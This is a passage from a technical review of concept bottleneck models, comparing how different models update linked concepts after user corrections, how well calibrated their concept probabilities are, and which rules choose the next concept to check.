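In the earlier example with two concepts and two classes, correcting the breast concept to yellow leaves four possible combinations. For class A, the energy is 2 with a yellow belly and 3 without one. For class B, it is 5 with a yellow belly and 3 without one. The normalising sum falls from 1.391 to 0.242. The probability of a yellow belly rises from 0.17 to 0.59, and that of class A from 0.20 to 0.77.

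Each correction halves the number of concept combinations, but with 112 concepts, ten corrections still leave about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations for each species. The program can instead hold the corrected values fixed and search again for the lowest energy. In the example, the lowest-energy combination is now class A with a yellow belly, so one correction changes both the other concept and the class.

As before, the result depends on where the search starts. If the belly and the two classes all start at 0.5, the search finds this answer. If it starts close to the old answer, class B without a yellow belly, it stays there with an energy of 3. Changing both the belly and the class would lower the energy to 2, but changing the belly alone would raise it to 5 and changing the class alone would leave it at 3.

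The small weight that Xu and colleagues give the global energy in their searches, 0.01, may be another obstacle. At that weight, correcting the breast in the example would raise the probability of a yellow belly only from 0.268 to 0.270.

Xu and colleagues corrected increasing shares of the concepts on CUB, CelebA and AWA2. ECBM got more individual concepts right than the other models at every share, and it got the full set right more often. But ECBM's concepts were already more accurate before the first correction, so these results don't show on their own that corrections spread to other concepts. A more direct test would count how many uncorrected concepts change from wrong to right.

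ECBM's class accuracy after corrections was lower than that of the ordinary CBM and of CEM with RandInt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to those models' strict bottlenecks, which allow a few correct concepts to greatly improve the class prediction. In ECBM, the class energy depends only on the photograph, so correcting concepts doesn't change it. If that energy strongly favours the wrong species, the corrected concepts have to outweigh it through a term with a hundredth of its weight.

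This explanation fits the CBM better than CEM, whose vectors also carry image information beyond what the concept labels describe. For CEM, Xu and colleagues point to RandInt, which they did not use for ECBM. They also say that ECBM is mainly meant to answer conditional queries, not to improve class accuracy.

### Moving the logits of a Gaussian

A stochastic CBM (SCBM) links the concepts' logits, but a user corrects a concept with a 0 or a 1, so the program has to choose a logit for each corrected concept before it can update the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted this logit to always move towards the user's answer, but not so far that it overrides everything the network predicted from the image.

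They first draw a 99% confidence region around the predicted mean logits of the corrected concepts. Within it, the program looks for the logits that make the user's answers most probable, moving each one only in the direction of its answer. It then updates the rest with the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian:

new mean of the rest = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S Σ_S,S⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S).

Here η_S holds the chosen logits, μ_S and μ_rest are the original means, Σ_S,S is the covariance among the corrected concepts, and Σ_rest,S is the covariance between the remaining concepts and the corrected ones. The variances also shrink, because the correction leaves less uncertainty. The program then samples the remaining concepts from the new distribution. It gives the label predictor the user's exact 0 or 1 for each corrected concept, so the chosen logits are used only for the update.

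Suppose two concepts have mean logits of −1, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and the user marks the first as present. For one concept, the 99% region extends 2.58 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A higher logit always makes "present" more probable, so the program sets the first logit to the upper end of the region, 1.58. The second concept's mean logit then rises to −1 + 0.8 × 2.58 = 1.06, its variance falls from 1 to 0.36, and the probability that it is present rises from 0.30 to about 0.73.

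The rule changes the second concept's probability much more than exact conditioning on the model's joint distribution would. Many logits are compatible with "present", including negative ones, since a concept with a logit of −1 is still present 27% of the time. Exact conditioning averages over all of them, weighting each by its probability given the user's answer, and gives the second concept a probability of about 0.39.

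Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with three others on CUB, using intervention AUC, the class accuracy averaged over all steps as the program corrects one concept after another. One of the other rules sets the corrected concept's probability to 0.05 or 0.95, another sets it to a value just short of 0 or 1, and the third is the percentile rule. The table shows the result of each rule for the example, using 0.99 for "just short of 1", and then the AUC in percent for two fully trained SCBMs.

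| Rule | Chosen logit in the example | Second concept's mean logit | AUC, global covariance | AUC, per-image covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% region | 1.58 | 1.06 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Probability 0.05 or 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.16 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Probability just short of 0 or 1 | 4.60 | 3.48 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| 5th or 95th percentile | Depends on the data | Depends on the data | 95.7 | 96.5 |

Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the region rule worked better than percentiles on CUB and that the region's exact size hardly mattered. In the later comparison, no rule was best in every setting. The choice of rule made almost no difference with per-image covariances, while the rule with the largest push did best with a global covariance. A large push may often be right on CUB, because the labels are assigned per species and one answer can determine many others.

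The choice of rule matters more after training with simulated corrections. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one post-hoc SCBM this way, using the rule that sets probabilities just short of 0 or 1. With the same rule in testing, its AUC was 97.1%, against 96.8% for the version without such training and 95.5% for the original CBM. With the percentile rule in testing, the AUC of the model trained with corrections fell to 90.4%. Anyone who trains a model this way should therefore keep the same rule when people use it.

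Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared SCBMs with a hard CBM, an autoregressive CBM and a CEM trained without RandInt on CUB, CIFAR-10 and artificial data, with ten training runs of each model. Concept and class accuracy rose fastest in the SCBMs, especially over the first few corrections. The per-image version did better on the photographs, while the global version was slightly ahead on the artificial data, whose true covariance was the same for every example.

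### Reweighting the latent classes

The latent class model (LC-CBM) needs no chosen logit. Park updates the weight of each latent class k by Bayes' rule:

new πₖ ∝ πₖ(x) × ∏ p(cⱼ | k, x), with the product over the corrected concepts j.

A latent class gains weight if the user's answers have a high probability under it. The concept probabilities within each class stay the same, so the updated prediction for any other concept is the average of its probabilities across the classes, weighted by the new class weights.

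Suppose there are two latent classes with weights 0.25 and 0.75. Each of two concepts has a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the second concept has a probability of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The user then marks the first concept as present. The class weights become proportional to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. The second concept's probability is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the user had marked the first concept as absent, the second concept's probability would have fallen to 0.13.

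Each new correction needs one multiplication per latent class, and the order of the corrections doesn't affect the final weights. Park calls this update exact, but it is exact only for the distribution the model has learned, so a link that training missed or exaggerated will still give a wrong update.

### Reweighting samples

The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues predicts the concepts in a fixed order. If the user corrects the first concept, the program passes its true value to the networks that predict the later concepts, and their predictions change directly. Correcting a later concept should also change the predictions for earlier ones, but the program has already sampled those by the time it reaches the correction.

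Vandenhirtz and colleagues and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describe how to update the other concepts after a correction using importance sampling, which reweights samples. The program draws many sets of concepts in the usual order but keeps the corrected concept at its true value. It then weights each set by the model's probability for that value, given the concepts drawn before it.

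In the example of the blurred photograph, the order is breast, then belly. The program samples a yellow breast 40% of the time. If the user confirms a yellow belly, samples with a yellow breast get a weight of 0.95 and the others about 0.12. The probability of a yellow breast rises to

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.12) = 0.84.

The estimate approaches the model's exact answer as the number of samples grows. But if the model assigned the user's answers a low probability, a few samples can get nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

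In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments, the autoregressive model gained more from corrections than the hard CBM, but its concept accuracy rose less than the SCBM's. Its class accuracy matched or exceeded the SCBM's only when nearly all the concepts were correct. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this late gain to the autoregressive model's label predictor, which was trained on true concepts.

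### Updates without a joint distribution

A program can also use a correction to update other concepts without modelling how probable each combination of concepts is. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a method by Singhi and colleagues that trains a separate network to revise all of a CBM's concepts after a correction. The method can work with an existing CBM, but it doesn't give the user an explicit description of which concepts occur together.

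*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a hierarchy in which some concepts entail others. In one example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. When the user corrects "electrical equipment", the program also changes "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment". The predicted class becomes correct only with these extra changes. Such a hierarchy works well for one-way logical links, since a room without electrical equipment can't have a circuit breaker. It is less useful for concepts like yellow breasts and yellow bellies, where neither entails the other.

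### One comparison of all the models

Park, a statistician at Seoul National University who wrote the LC-CBM paper alone, published a comparison in November 2026. On CUB, Park ran ECBM with a ResNet-18 image encoder, while Xu and colleagues had used the much deeper ResNet-101. At each step, the program corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. The table gives intervention AUC in percent. For CIFAR-100, it covers the first 100 of 892 possible corrections.

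| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 86.3 | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| CEM, without RandInt | 87.5 | 79.1 | 44.3 |
| Hard CBM | 96.0 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| Global SCBM | 97.6 | 82.5 | 47.6 |
| Per-image SCBM | 98.0 | 83.0 | 48.5 |
| LC-CBM | 99.3 | 84.5 | 51.0 |
| LC-CEM | 99.3 | 87.2 | 53.3 |

The AUC on CUB makes the differences between the better models look small, because it averages over 112 corrections and most models are nearly perfect long before the last one. A real user might make five corrections, after which class accuracy was 96.9% for the LC-CBM, 87.5% for the SCBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM.

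These are large gains, but CUB's species-level labels make them easier to achieve. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough in principle to separate 200 species without a photograph. On the two CIFAR datasets, where concept labels vary within a class, the LC-CBM leads the hard CBM by 2.5 and 5.9 points.

ECBM had the lowest AUC on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy over the series of corrections was 33.3%, below the 37.6% it had at the start, so the corrections lowered accuracy on average. ECBM's direct path from the image to the class can't explain the drop by itself, since it would only limit the gain. The small encoder may have been a disadvantage, and ECBM's class accuracy is very sensitive to its energy weights, so other settings might give a better result. Park's results still agree with those of Xu and colleagues on the main point, that ECBM's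 class predictions benefit less from corrections than an ordinary CBM's.

LC-CEM, Park's version of CEM with latent classes, keeps CEM's vectors and label predictor but replaces the independent concept probabilities with a mixture over the latent classes. A correction reweights these classes, which changes the probabilities of the other concepts and therefore the combination of vectors that the label predictor receives. LC-CEM's AUC was 8 to 12 points higher than CEM's. On the CIFAR datasets, LC-CEM also did better than LC-CBM, perhaps because its vectors carry useful image details that the concept list leaves out. But Park trained both CEMs without RandInt, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain over a CEM trained with corrections.

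Park also ran two experiments that help separate the effect of linking concepts from other differences. The first varied the number of latent classes. With one class, the concepts are independent given the image, and the AUC on CIFAR-100 was 44.8%. It rose to 48.9% with ten classes and 51.2% with 200. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised the AUC from 83.0% to 84.5%. The rest of the model and its training stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the links themselves help.

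The second experiment concerned the extra loss that trains the LC-CBM's label predictor on true concepts. The hard CBM and the SCBMs in the main comparison did not have this loss. Park added it to two of them on CIFAR-10 and removed it from the LC-CBM:

| Model | AUC without the extra loss | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| Per-image SCBM | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| LC-CBM | 82.7 | 84.5 |

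The LC-CBM's lead over the SCBM shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5 when every model is trained with the extra loss, and the SCBM is slightly ahead when none is. So on this dataset, most of the LC-CBM's lead comes from training the label predictor on true concepts, which also helped Koh and colleagues' independent models. Exact updating seems to add little there. Park did not report this test for CUB or CIFAR-100, where the lead may depend less on the extra loss.

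### Why the first corrections can lower accuracy

On both CIFAR datasets, the SCBM's class accuracy fell after the first few corrections before rising, while the LC-CBM's rose steadily. Park blames the rule that chooses the corrected logit. The program corrects the most uncertain concepts first, and if their logits have a large variance, the region allows a large move. All the linked logits then move too, some in the wrong direction. The gap between 0.73 and 0.39 in the example above shows how large the excess can be.

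Vandenhirtz and colleagues saw a related problem on CIFAR-10 when they corrected concepts in random order. The SCBM's concept accuracy improved from the start, but its class accuracy at first did not. They suspect the cause is noise in the CLIP labels, which means a correction may set a concept to a value that has little to do with the picture. The two explanations are compatible, since a large push does more damage when the corrected value is wrong.

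Correcting a concept can also lower accuracy in models that don't link concepts. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn to compensate for the concept predictor's regular mistakes. Suppose the concept predictor always misses the yellow throat of one species. The label predictor may learn that a yellow breast without a yellow throat indicates that species. When a user corrects the throat, the pattern disappears, and the prediction may change from right to wrong. Further corrections can repair this if they supply enough evidence for the true species.

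Training the label predictor on true concepts avoids that problem, but it then never learns to handle the concept predictor's mistakes. After a few corrections, its input mixes true values with uncorrected errors, and the combination may not match any class. On CIFAR-100, the first corrections lowered the autoregressive model's accuracy, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the model's two separately trained parts.

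Leakage is another possible cause, because correcting a concept can erase class information that its score carried. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty meant to keep such information out of the concept layer. With the penalty, class accuracy rose each time the program corrected another group of concepts. Hard CBMs, which also leak little, started well below these models and gained slowly from the first few corrections, especially on AWA2. So reducing leakage can prevent the early fall in accuracy, but it doesn't make a single correction very informative.

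### Time per correction

Park used one graphics card to time an update that reveals ten concepts for each of 512 images and then predicts the images' classes. The LC-CBM had ten latent classes. Times are in milliseconds for the whole batch.

| Number of concepts | Hard CBM | Per-image SCBM | LC-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 673 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 725 | 1.4 |
| 900 | 1.7 | 1,189 | 2.8 |

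The SCBM takes hundreds of times as long as the other two because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. Averaged over the batch, it takes only about 1.3 milliseconds per image with 100 concepts and 2.3 with 900. Someone correcting one photograph at a time would probably not notice the delay, but it matters more for a program that simulates many corrections, for example to train a model or choose which concept to ask about next.

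Most of the delay also seems avoidable. The rule that sets a corrected probability just short of 0 or 1 uses only the Gaussian formula, with no optimisation, and it did about as well as the region rule in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests.

There are no comparable timings for the autoregressive CBM, which has to draw and weight new samples after a correction, or for ECBM, which has to repeat its gradient search.

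## Judging concept probabilities and choosing what to check

Few people would check 112 concepts for a single photograph. If someone has time for only five, the program usually picks those whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. This works only if the probabilities are informative, because an absent concept with a probability of 0.99 would be among the last to be checked.

### Two scores for a probability

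Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. ECE groups predictions with similar probabilities, compares each group's average probability with the share of cases in which the concept is present, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

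Suppose a model gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.8 in five photographs and 0.2 in another five. The breast is in fact yellow in three of the first five and one of the second five. Then

Brier score = (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² + 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.22,

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10.

Changing 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. But a model that gave all ten photographs a probability of 0.4, the overall share with yellow breasts, would also have an ECE of zero. It would be useless for deciding which photographs to check, and its Brier score would be 0.24.

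Poor calibration doesn't always change which concept the program chooses to check. If every logit is twice as large as it should be, the same concept still has the probability closest to 0.5. The exact probabilities matter more when the program estimates how much an answer would change the class prediction, or decides whether a prediction needs checking.

### Calibration in Park's comparison

Park computed the ECE separately for each concept and averaged the results, given here in percent.

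| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 3.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| CEM | 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Hard CBM | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Soft CBM | 2.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Global SCBM | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Per-image SCBM | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| LC-CBM | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| LC-CEM | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The Brier scores differ less. On CIFAR-10, they range from 9.5% for the LC-CBM to 10.5% for the soft and hard CBMs. On Park's artificial data, the soft CBM scored 28.4%, worse than the 25% it would have scored by always predicting a probability of 0.5, because its confident mistakes raised its score more than its correct predictions lowered it. The LC-CBM scored 24.2%, only slightly better than always predicting 0.5.

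Adding latent classes to CEM cut its ECE on CIFAR-10 from 7.5% to 1.4%, which is fairly direct evidence that a joint model can improve the individual probabilities. Joint models don't always do this. The autoregressive CBM also links its concepts, but in Vandenhirtz and colleagues' experiments its ECE on CIFAR-10 was 6.1%, higher than that of Park's hard CBM.

These scores depend on the labels. On the two CIFAR datasets, a model counts as calibrated if its probabilities match CLIP's labels, even where those labels are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) addresses a similar problem with labels written by language models. It estimates how uncertain each label is, with guarantees that hold for any data distribution, and uses those estimates in training. CUB's concept labels are set by species, so a yellow belly counts as present even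 when a branch hides it, and a model can score well by confidently predicting concepts that aren't visible in the image.

Good concept probabilities don't guarantee good class probabilities either. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, Park varied the weight on the LC-CBM's concept loss. The ECE of the class predictions was 6.3% at a weight of 1, 1.3% at 0.3 and 5.6% at 0.1, while the concept ECE stayed between 1.0% and 1.7%.

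### A possible reason for ECBM's high error

ECBM's concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.8%, slightly above the hard CBM's 85.4%, yet its ECE was twice as high. Park doesn't explain why.

The search for the lowest energy may be responsible, because a concept's value at the lowest point is often 0 or 1 even when the evidence is weak. In the earlier example with two concepts and two classes, the search moves the value for "yellow belly" towards 0, although its exact probability is 0.17. The final value may depend on the number of search steps as well as on the photograph, so there is little reason to expect it to behave like a probability.

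The figures are compatible with this. If ECBM produced only zeros and ones, its ECE would equal its error rate, which is 14.2% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on CIFAR-100. Its actual ECE is a little over three quarters of that on both datasets. But CEM is also poorly calibrated, even though it uses no search. ECBM's separate energies can also count the same evidence twice, which would push probabilities towards the extremes.

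The explanation still needs a test. One could take a trained ECBM and calculate each concept's probability from the concept energy alone. If the ECE fell sharply, the network's evidence would be sound and the fault would lie in the search or in the way the energies combine. With ten concepts, a program could also sum over all 1,024 combinations for each class and compare the exact probabilities with the values from the search, which would distinguish between those two causes.

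### ProbCBM: an uncertainty for each concept

*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProbCBM, which gives each concept a probability and a separate measure of uncertainty. The model is designed for ambiguous photographs, such as those where a bird faces away from the camera or evening light may change its colours.

For each concept, the network turns the image into a Gaussian distribution over vectors, with a mean and one variance per dimension. The model also learns two fixed points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". A vector z drawn from the Gaussian gives the probability

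p(present | z) = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)),

where the bars denote distance and a is a learned positive number. The closer z is to z⁺ relative to z⁻, the higher the probability. The program averages this over several draws.

In a one-dimensional case with z⁺ = 1, z⁻ = −1 and a = 2, if the Gaussian is narrow and centred on 1, every draw lands near 1 and the probability is about 0.98. If the Gaussian is wide with the same centre, three draws might land at −1, 1 and 3. Their probabilities are 0.02, 0.98 and 0.98, which average 0.66.

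A concept's uncertainty is the geometric mean of its Gaussian's variances. During training, a penalty pulls each Gaussian towards a standard normal distribution, which stops the variances from shrinking to zero. To predict the class, the model joins the vectors sampled for all the concepts, passes them through a linear layer and compares the result with one learned point per class. Because the vectors are sampled, uncertainty about the concepts carries over to the class prediction.

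ProbCBM gives each concept its own Gaussian and doesn't link them, so correcting one concept doesn't update the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore expected it to gain no more from corrections than a CEM does.

### Tests on ambiguous images

Kim and colleagues first used artificial images of four handwritten digits, some with one digit removed. The concepts were the ten digits, and 0 and 1 never appeared together. ProbCBM was confident that an image had no 1 if it contained a 0, but highly uncertain if it contained neither, although a person could easily see that there was no 1. Training had randomly blanked out parts of the images, so a missing digit could have been hidden. Covering the top half of a digit also raised the uncertainty for that digit and for the class.

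One test on CUB covered a 64-by-64-pixel square at the centre of each photograph, less than 5% of its area, and counted how often the uncertainty rose. It rose in more photographs with ProbCBM than with a CBM, a CEM, or a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random units. The count treats small and large increases alike. In a further test, larger blanked-out squares and stronger colour shifts produced larger increases in uncertainty.

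The most relevant test for choosing what to check sorted the CUB test data into ten equal groups by ProbCBM's uncertainty. Concept and class accuracy were lower in the more uncertain groups. Correcting the most uncertain groups of concepts first also raised class accuracy faster than correcting them in random order. Because this comparison was only with random order, it doesn't show whether ProbCBM's uncertainty is a better guide than how far a concept's predicted probability is from 0.5.

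The Gaussians had little effect on accuracy. On CUB, ProbCBM reached 68.0% class accuracy, compared with 67.7% for a version with fixed vectors and 67.0% for a CBM.

However, a later paper, *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), found that ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts in randomly chosen test images. The paper's own model, which measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), gave higher values. Part of the difference may arise because the paper measured ProbCBM's uncertainty by multiplying the variances together, whereas Kim and colleagues took their geometric mean. With ten dimensions and a variance of 0.8 in each, the geometric mean is 0.8 but the product is only 0.11. The concepts rank in the same order either way, but once the products are rescaled to between 0 and 1, many moderately uncertain concepts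 would look almost certain.

### Rules for choosing the next concept

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection rules. The last column gives the number of passes through the label predictor when there are k concepts.

| Rule | Concept to check next | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any that remains | 1 |
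| Most uncertain | The one with a probability closest to 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution | The one whose predicted value contributes most to the class scores | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose answer should change the class probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected information gain | The one whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the class most | 2k + 2 |

They also included a rule that picks the concept with the largest error. It did very well, but it needs the true values, so it only indicates how much the other rules could improve.

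If p is the probability that a concept is present, its expected information gain is

H(y) − [p H(y | present) + (1 − p) H(y | absent)].

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class is certain. Suppose a photograph shows one of two species that differ only in the crown, and the model gives "black crown" a probability of 0.8 and "buff legs" 0.5. Under the most-uncertain rule, we would check the legs, which gives no information about the species. Using information gain, we would check the crown, because that answer removes all the uncertainty about the species, 0.72 bits.

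In a standard CBM, the calculation includes only each answer's direct effect on the class. In a joint model, an answer also changes the predictions for the other concepts, and the calculation should include those changes. This takes little work in the LC-CBM and much more in an SCBM that uses the region rule.

On CUB, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the class error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. When one answer settled a whole group of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when they started with the most uncertain. The most-uncertain rule takes almost no computation, whereas the last two rules need 226 passes with 112 concepts, which is still little compared with the demand on an expert's time.

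No rule was best in every test. On SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images with concepts labelled by experts, expected change did best, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the leads on CUB. Even after every correction, about 29% of class predictions on SkinCon were wrong. Information gain did worse than random choice on CUB when the label predictor was trained on predicted rather than true concepts. On artificial data, it was the best usable rule when ten classes shared similar concepts, but worse than random choice when each class was distinct.

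Shin and colleagues found that sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of images reduced errors more than giving each image the same number of corrections. With a shared budget, the program could make more corrections on the hard images.

Park tested three of the rules with newer models. These are the per-image SCBM's class accuracies in percent, first after five corrections and then as intervention AUC.

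| Dataset and measure | Random | Most uncertain | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, five corrections | 76.1 | 87.9 | 84.4 |
| CUB, AUC | 93.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, five corrections | 67.4 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AUC | 80.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

On CIFAR-10, this SCBM starts at about 71%, so five corrections to the most uncertain concepts add almost nothing, while five chosen by information gain add nearly eight points. On CUB, choosing by uncertainty works better than choosing by information gain, perhaps because the species-level labels make almost any uncertain concept informative. The LC-CBM had the highest AUC under all three rules, including random choice, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing better concepts to correct.

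### Learning which concept to check

A program can also learn a selection rule from data. *Learning to Receive Help* presents IntCEM, a model with an extra network that chooses the next concept to check. The true answers are available during training, so the program can find the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the true class. The extra network learns to imitate that choice, and the rest of the model trains on the resulting series of corrections.

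The learned rule did as well as or better than CooP, an earlier rule that combines uncertainty with the expected change in the class prediction, and ran up to twice as fast. Learning the rule together with the model also worked better than adding it to an already trained model.

IntCEM's training seems to matter at least as much as the order in which concepts are corrected. After many corrections in random order, IntCEM was more accurate than a CEM corrected by an ideal rule that used the true class to pick the best concept at every step. A version of IntCEM trained on randomly chosen corrections did worse than the full model.

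This responsiveness has drawbacks. IntCEM's concept vectors contained more leaked class information than those of a CBM or CEM, and the paper warns that IntCEM's training makes the model respond more strongly to any intervention, including a malicious one.

### When to stop checking

Checking has a cost, and beyond some point it is simpler for a person to do the whole task. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this as

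work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks.

The model classifies a case when its class probability is far enough from 0.5 and leaves the rest to a person. If a person checked an average of four of the 27 concepts on each Sudoku board and the model then classified 60% of the boards, the work saved would be 0.60 − 4/27, or about 45%. This calculation gives every check the same weight by default, but users can give more weight to concepts that take longer to judge.

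### When the user is wrong

Most experiments simulate a user who never makes mistakes. Park instead flipped each answer with a probability of 10% or 20% and compared results when the program trusted every answer with results when it allowed for the error rate. The table gives intervention AUC in percent.

| Model | Use of answers | CUB, 10% wrong | CUB, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong |
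|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | Trusts them | 92.9 | 83.0 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Hard CBM | Allows for error | 83.4 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 74.6 |
| Per-image SCBM | Trusts them | 94.2 | 82.7 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
| Per-image SCBM | Allows for error | 91.1 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| LC-CBM | Trusts them | 95.9 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 67.3 |
| LC-CBM | Allows for error | 97.4 | 93.7 | 81.5 | 78.5 |

When 20% of answers are wrong but all are fully trusted, the LC-CBM loses its lead on CUB because each mistake also affects the linked concepts. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy falls below the 71.5% it reaches with no corrections.

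To allow for error, the LC-CBM replaces the probability that a concept is present in latent class k with the probability that the user says it is:

p(yes | k) = (1 − ε) p(present | k) + ε (1 − p(present | k)),

where ε is the error rate. Take the earlier example with two latent classes, in which one "present" answer raised the second concept's probability from 0.3 to 0.7. If the user is wrong 20% of the time, the same answer raises it to only 0.49. A second answer that fits the first would raise it further, while a contradictory one would pull it back. Linked concepts can therefore help to expose mistakes, as well as spread them.

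The comparison probably exaggerates the LC-CBM's advantage. It allowed for error in the other two models by setting a concept's probability to 1 − ε when the answer was "present". Suppose the hard CBM already gives a concept a probability of 0.95, and a user who is right 80% of the time confirms it. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 0.99, but this method lowers it to 0.80. A fairer baseline would be a hard CBM that combines its own prediction with the user's answer for each concept separately, which doesn't require a joint model.

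Park's program is also given the exact error rate, and its simulated errors are independent of one another. Real people are more likely to be wrong about the same difficult concepts, and one misunderstanding could produce several wrong answers that appear to support each other.

A user's answer can also cause harm when the user has made no mistake. Shin and colleagues examined a common practice, used by Koh and colleagues' simulated user, of marking a concept as absent when the relevant part of the bird isn't visible. When they applied it to photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the class error rose to more than seven times its original level. If the user can't judge a concept because the wing is hidden, the system should keep the model's prediction for that concept.

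Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, so the majority vote gives every black tern that label, even the few with white ones. For those few, a truthful answer of "white" can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Answers from real people

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people recruited online how sure they were about the concepts in bird photographs. Each participant judged all 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, for two photographs. For each group, they selected the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each one was. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. The researchers favoured difficult photographs, and both a CBM and a CEM had repeatedly misclassified about half of those used.

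Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though a few were very poorly calibrated. The many correct zeros they gave to rare options, such as purple, improved their scores. On average, participants gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely options and too high for likely ones. They may have saved effort by leaving out minor possibilities and rounding up to 100%. Collins and colleagues used each species' average CUB labels as the truth, but warn that these are not definitive. Someone who is rightly unsure about a bird's hidden back can therefore look badly calibrated.

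They then gave these answers to trained CEMs as corrections. Some answers corrected a wrong class prediction, but others made a right one wrong. The models improved much less than they do with perfect answers, even when an ideal rule chose the questions. Training on uncertain labels made up some of the difference. In experiments with simulated uncertainty, training with a moderate amount helped, but too much made the models worse.

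Simpler ways of asking also cause problems. CUB's original crowdworkers could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to decide what probability "probably" stands for, and their choice sometimes dramatically changed the accuracy after corrections. They also had to decide how to spread the remaining doubt over the other answers. Someone who marks a bill as "probably" dagger-shaped may be hesitating between two similar shapes but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections much less useful.

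The study measured how well people judge their own certainty and how existing models respond to their answers. The participants didn't work with a model, so the study doesn't show whether people and models together would identify birds better than either alone. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' user study, participants did improve a model's accuracy, but they edited class rules rather than correcting concepts.

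People's uncertainty also affects which question is worth asking. The concept the model is least sure about may concern a part of the bird that nobody can see. Information gain can account for this by treating the answer as unreliable. In the black crown example, a perfect answer provides 0.72 bits, one that is right 80% of the time provides only 0.18, and a guess provides none. A program would need to estimate how reliable each person is on each concept, which might take many answers on examples where the correct answer is already known.

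## Asking the model conditional questions

To find a mistaken association before it affects many predictions, a user has to ask about birds in general as well as about one photograph. The probability of a black crown for a Kentucky Warbler with a black bill is a general question of this kind. Xu and colleagues give formulas for four conditional queries:

- p(y | x, cₖ) is the probability of a species for one photograph, once the user has confirmed concept k.
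- p(cₖ | y) is the probability of concept k in a given species.
- p(cₖ | y, cⱼ) is the probability of concept k in birds of a given species that also have concept j.
- p(cₖ | cⱼ) is the probability of concept k in birds of any species that have concept j.

Only p(y | x, cₖ) contains a photograph x. For the other three, the program has to average over a dataset.

### Questions about one photograph

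The earlier energy table, with two concepts and two classes, is small enough to answer such questions exactly. Suppose the user has confirmed that the breast is yellow and also knows that the bird belongs to class A. Two rows remain, one with a yellow belly and a weight of 0.135, and one without and a weight of 0.050. So

p(belly | x, breast, A) = 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050) = 0.73.

For class B, the same calculation gives 0.12. If the user doesn't know the class, the program averages the two answers, weighting them by the class probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23. The result is 0.59, the same as for the correction in the earlier example.

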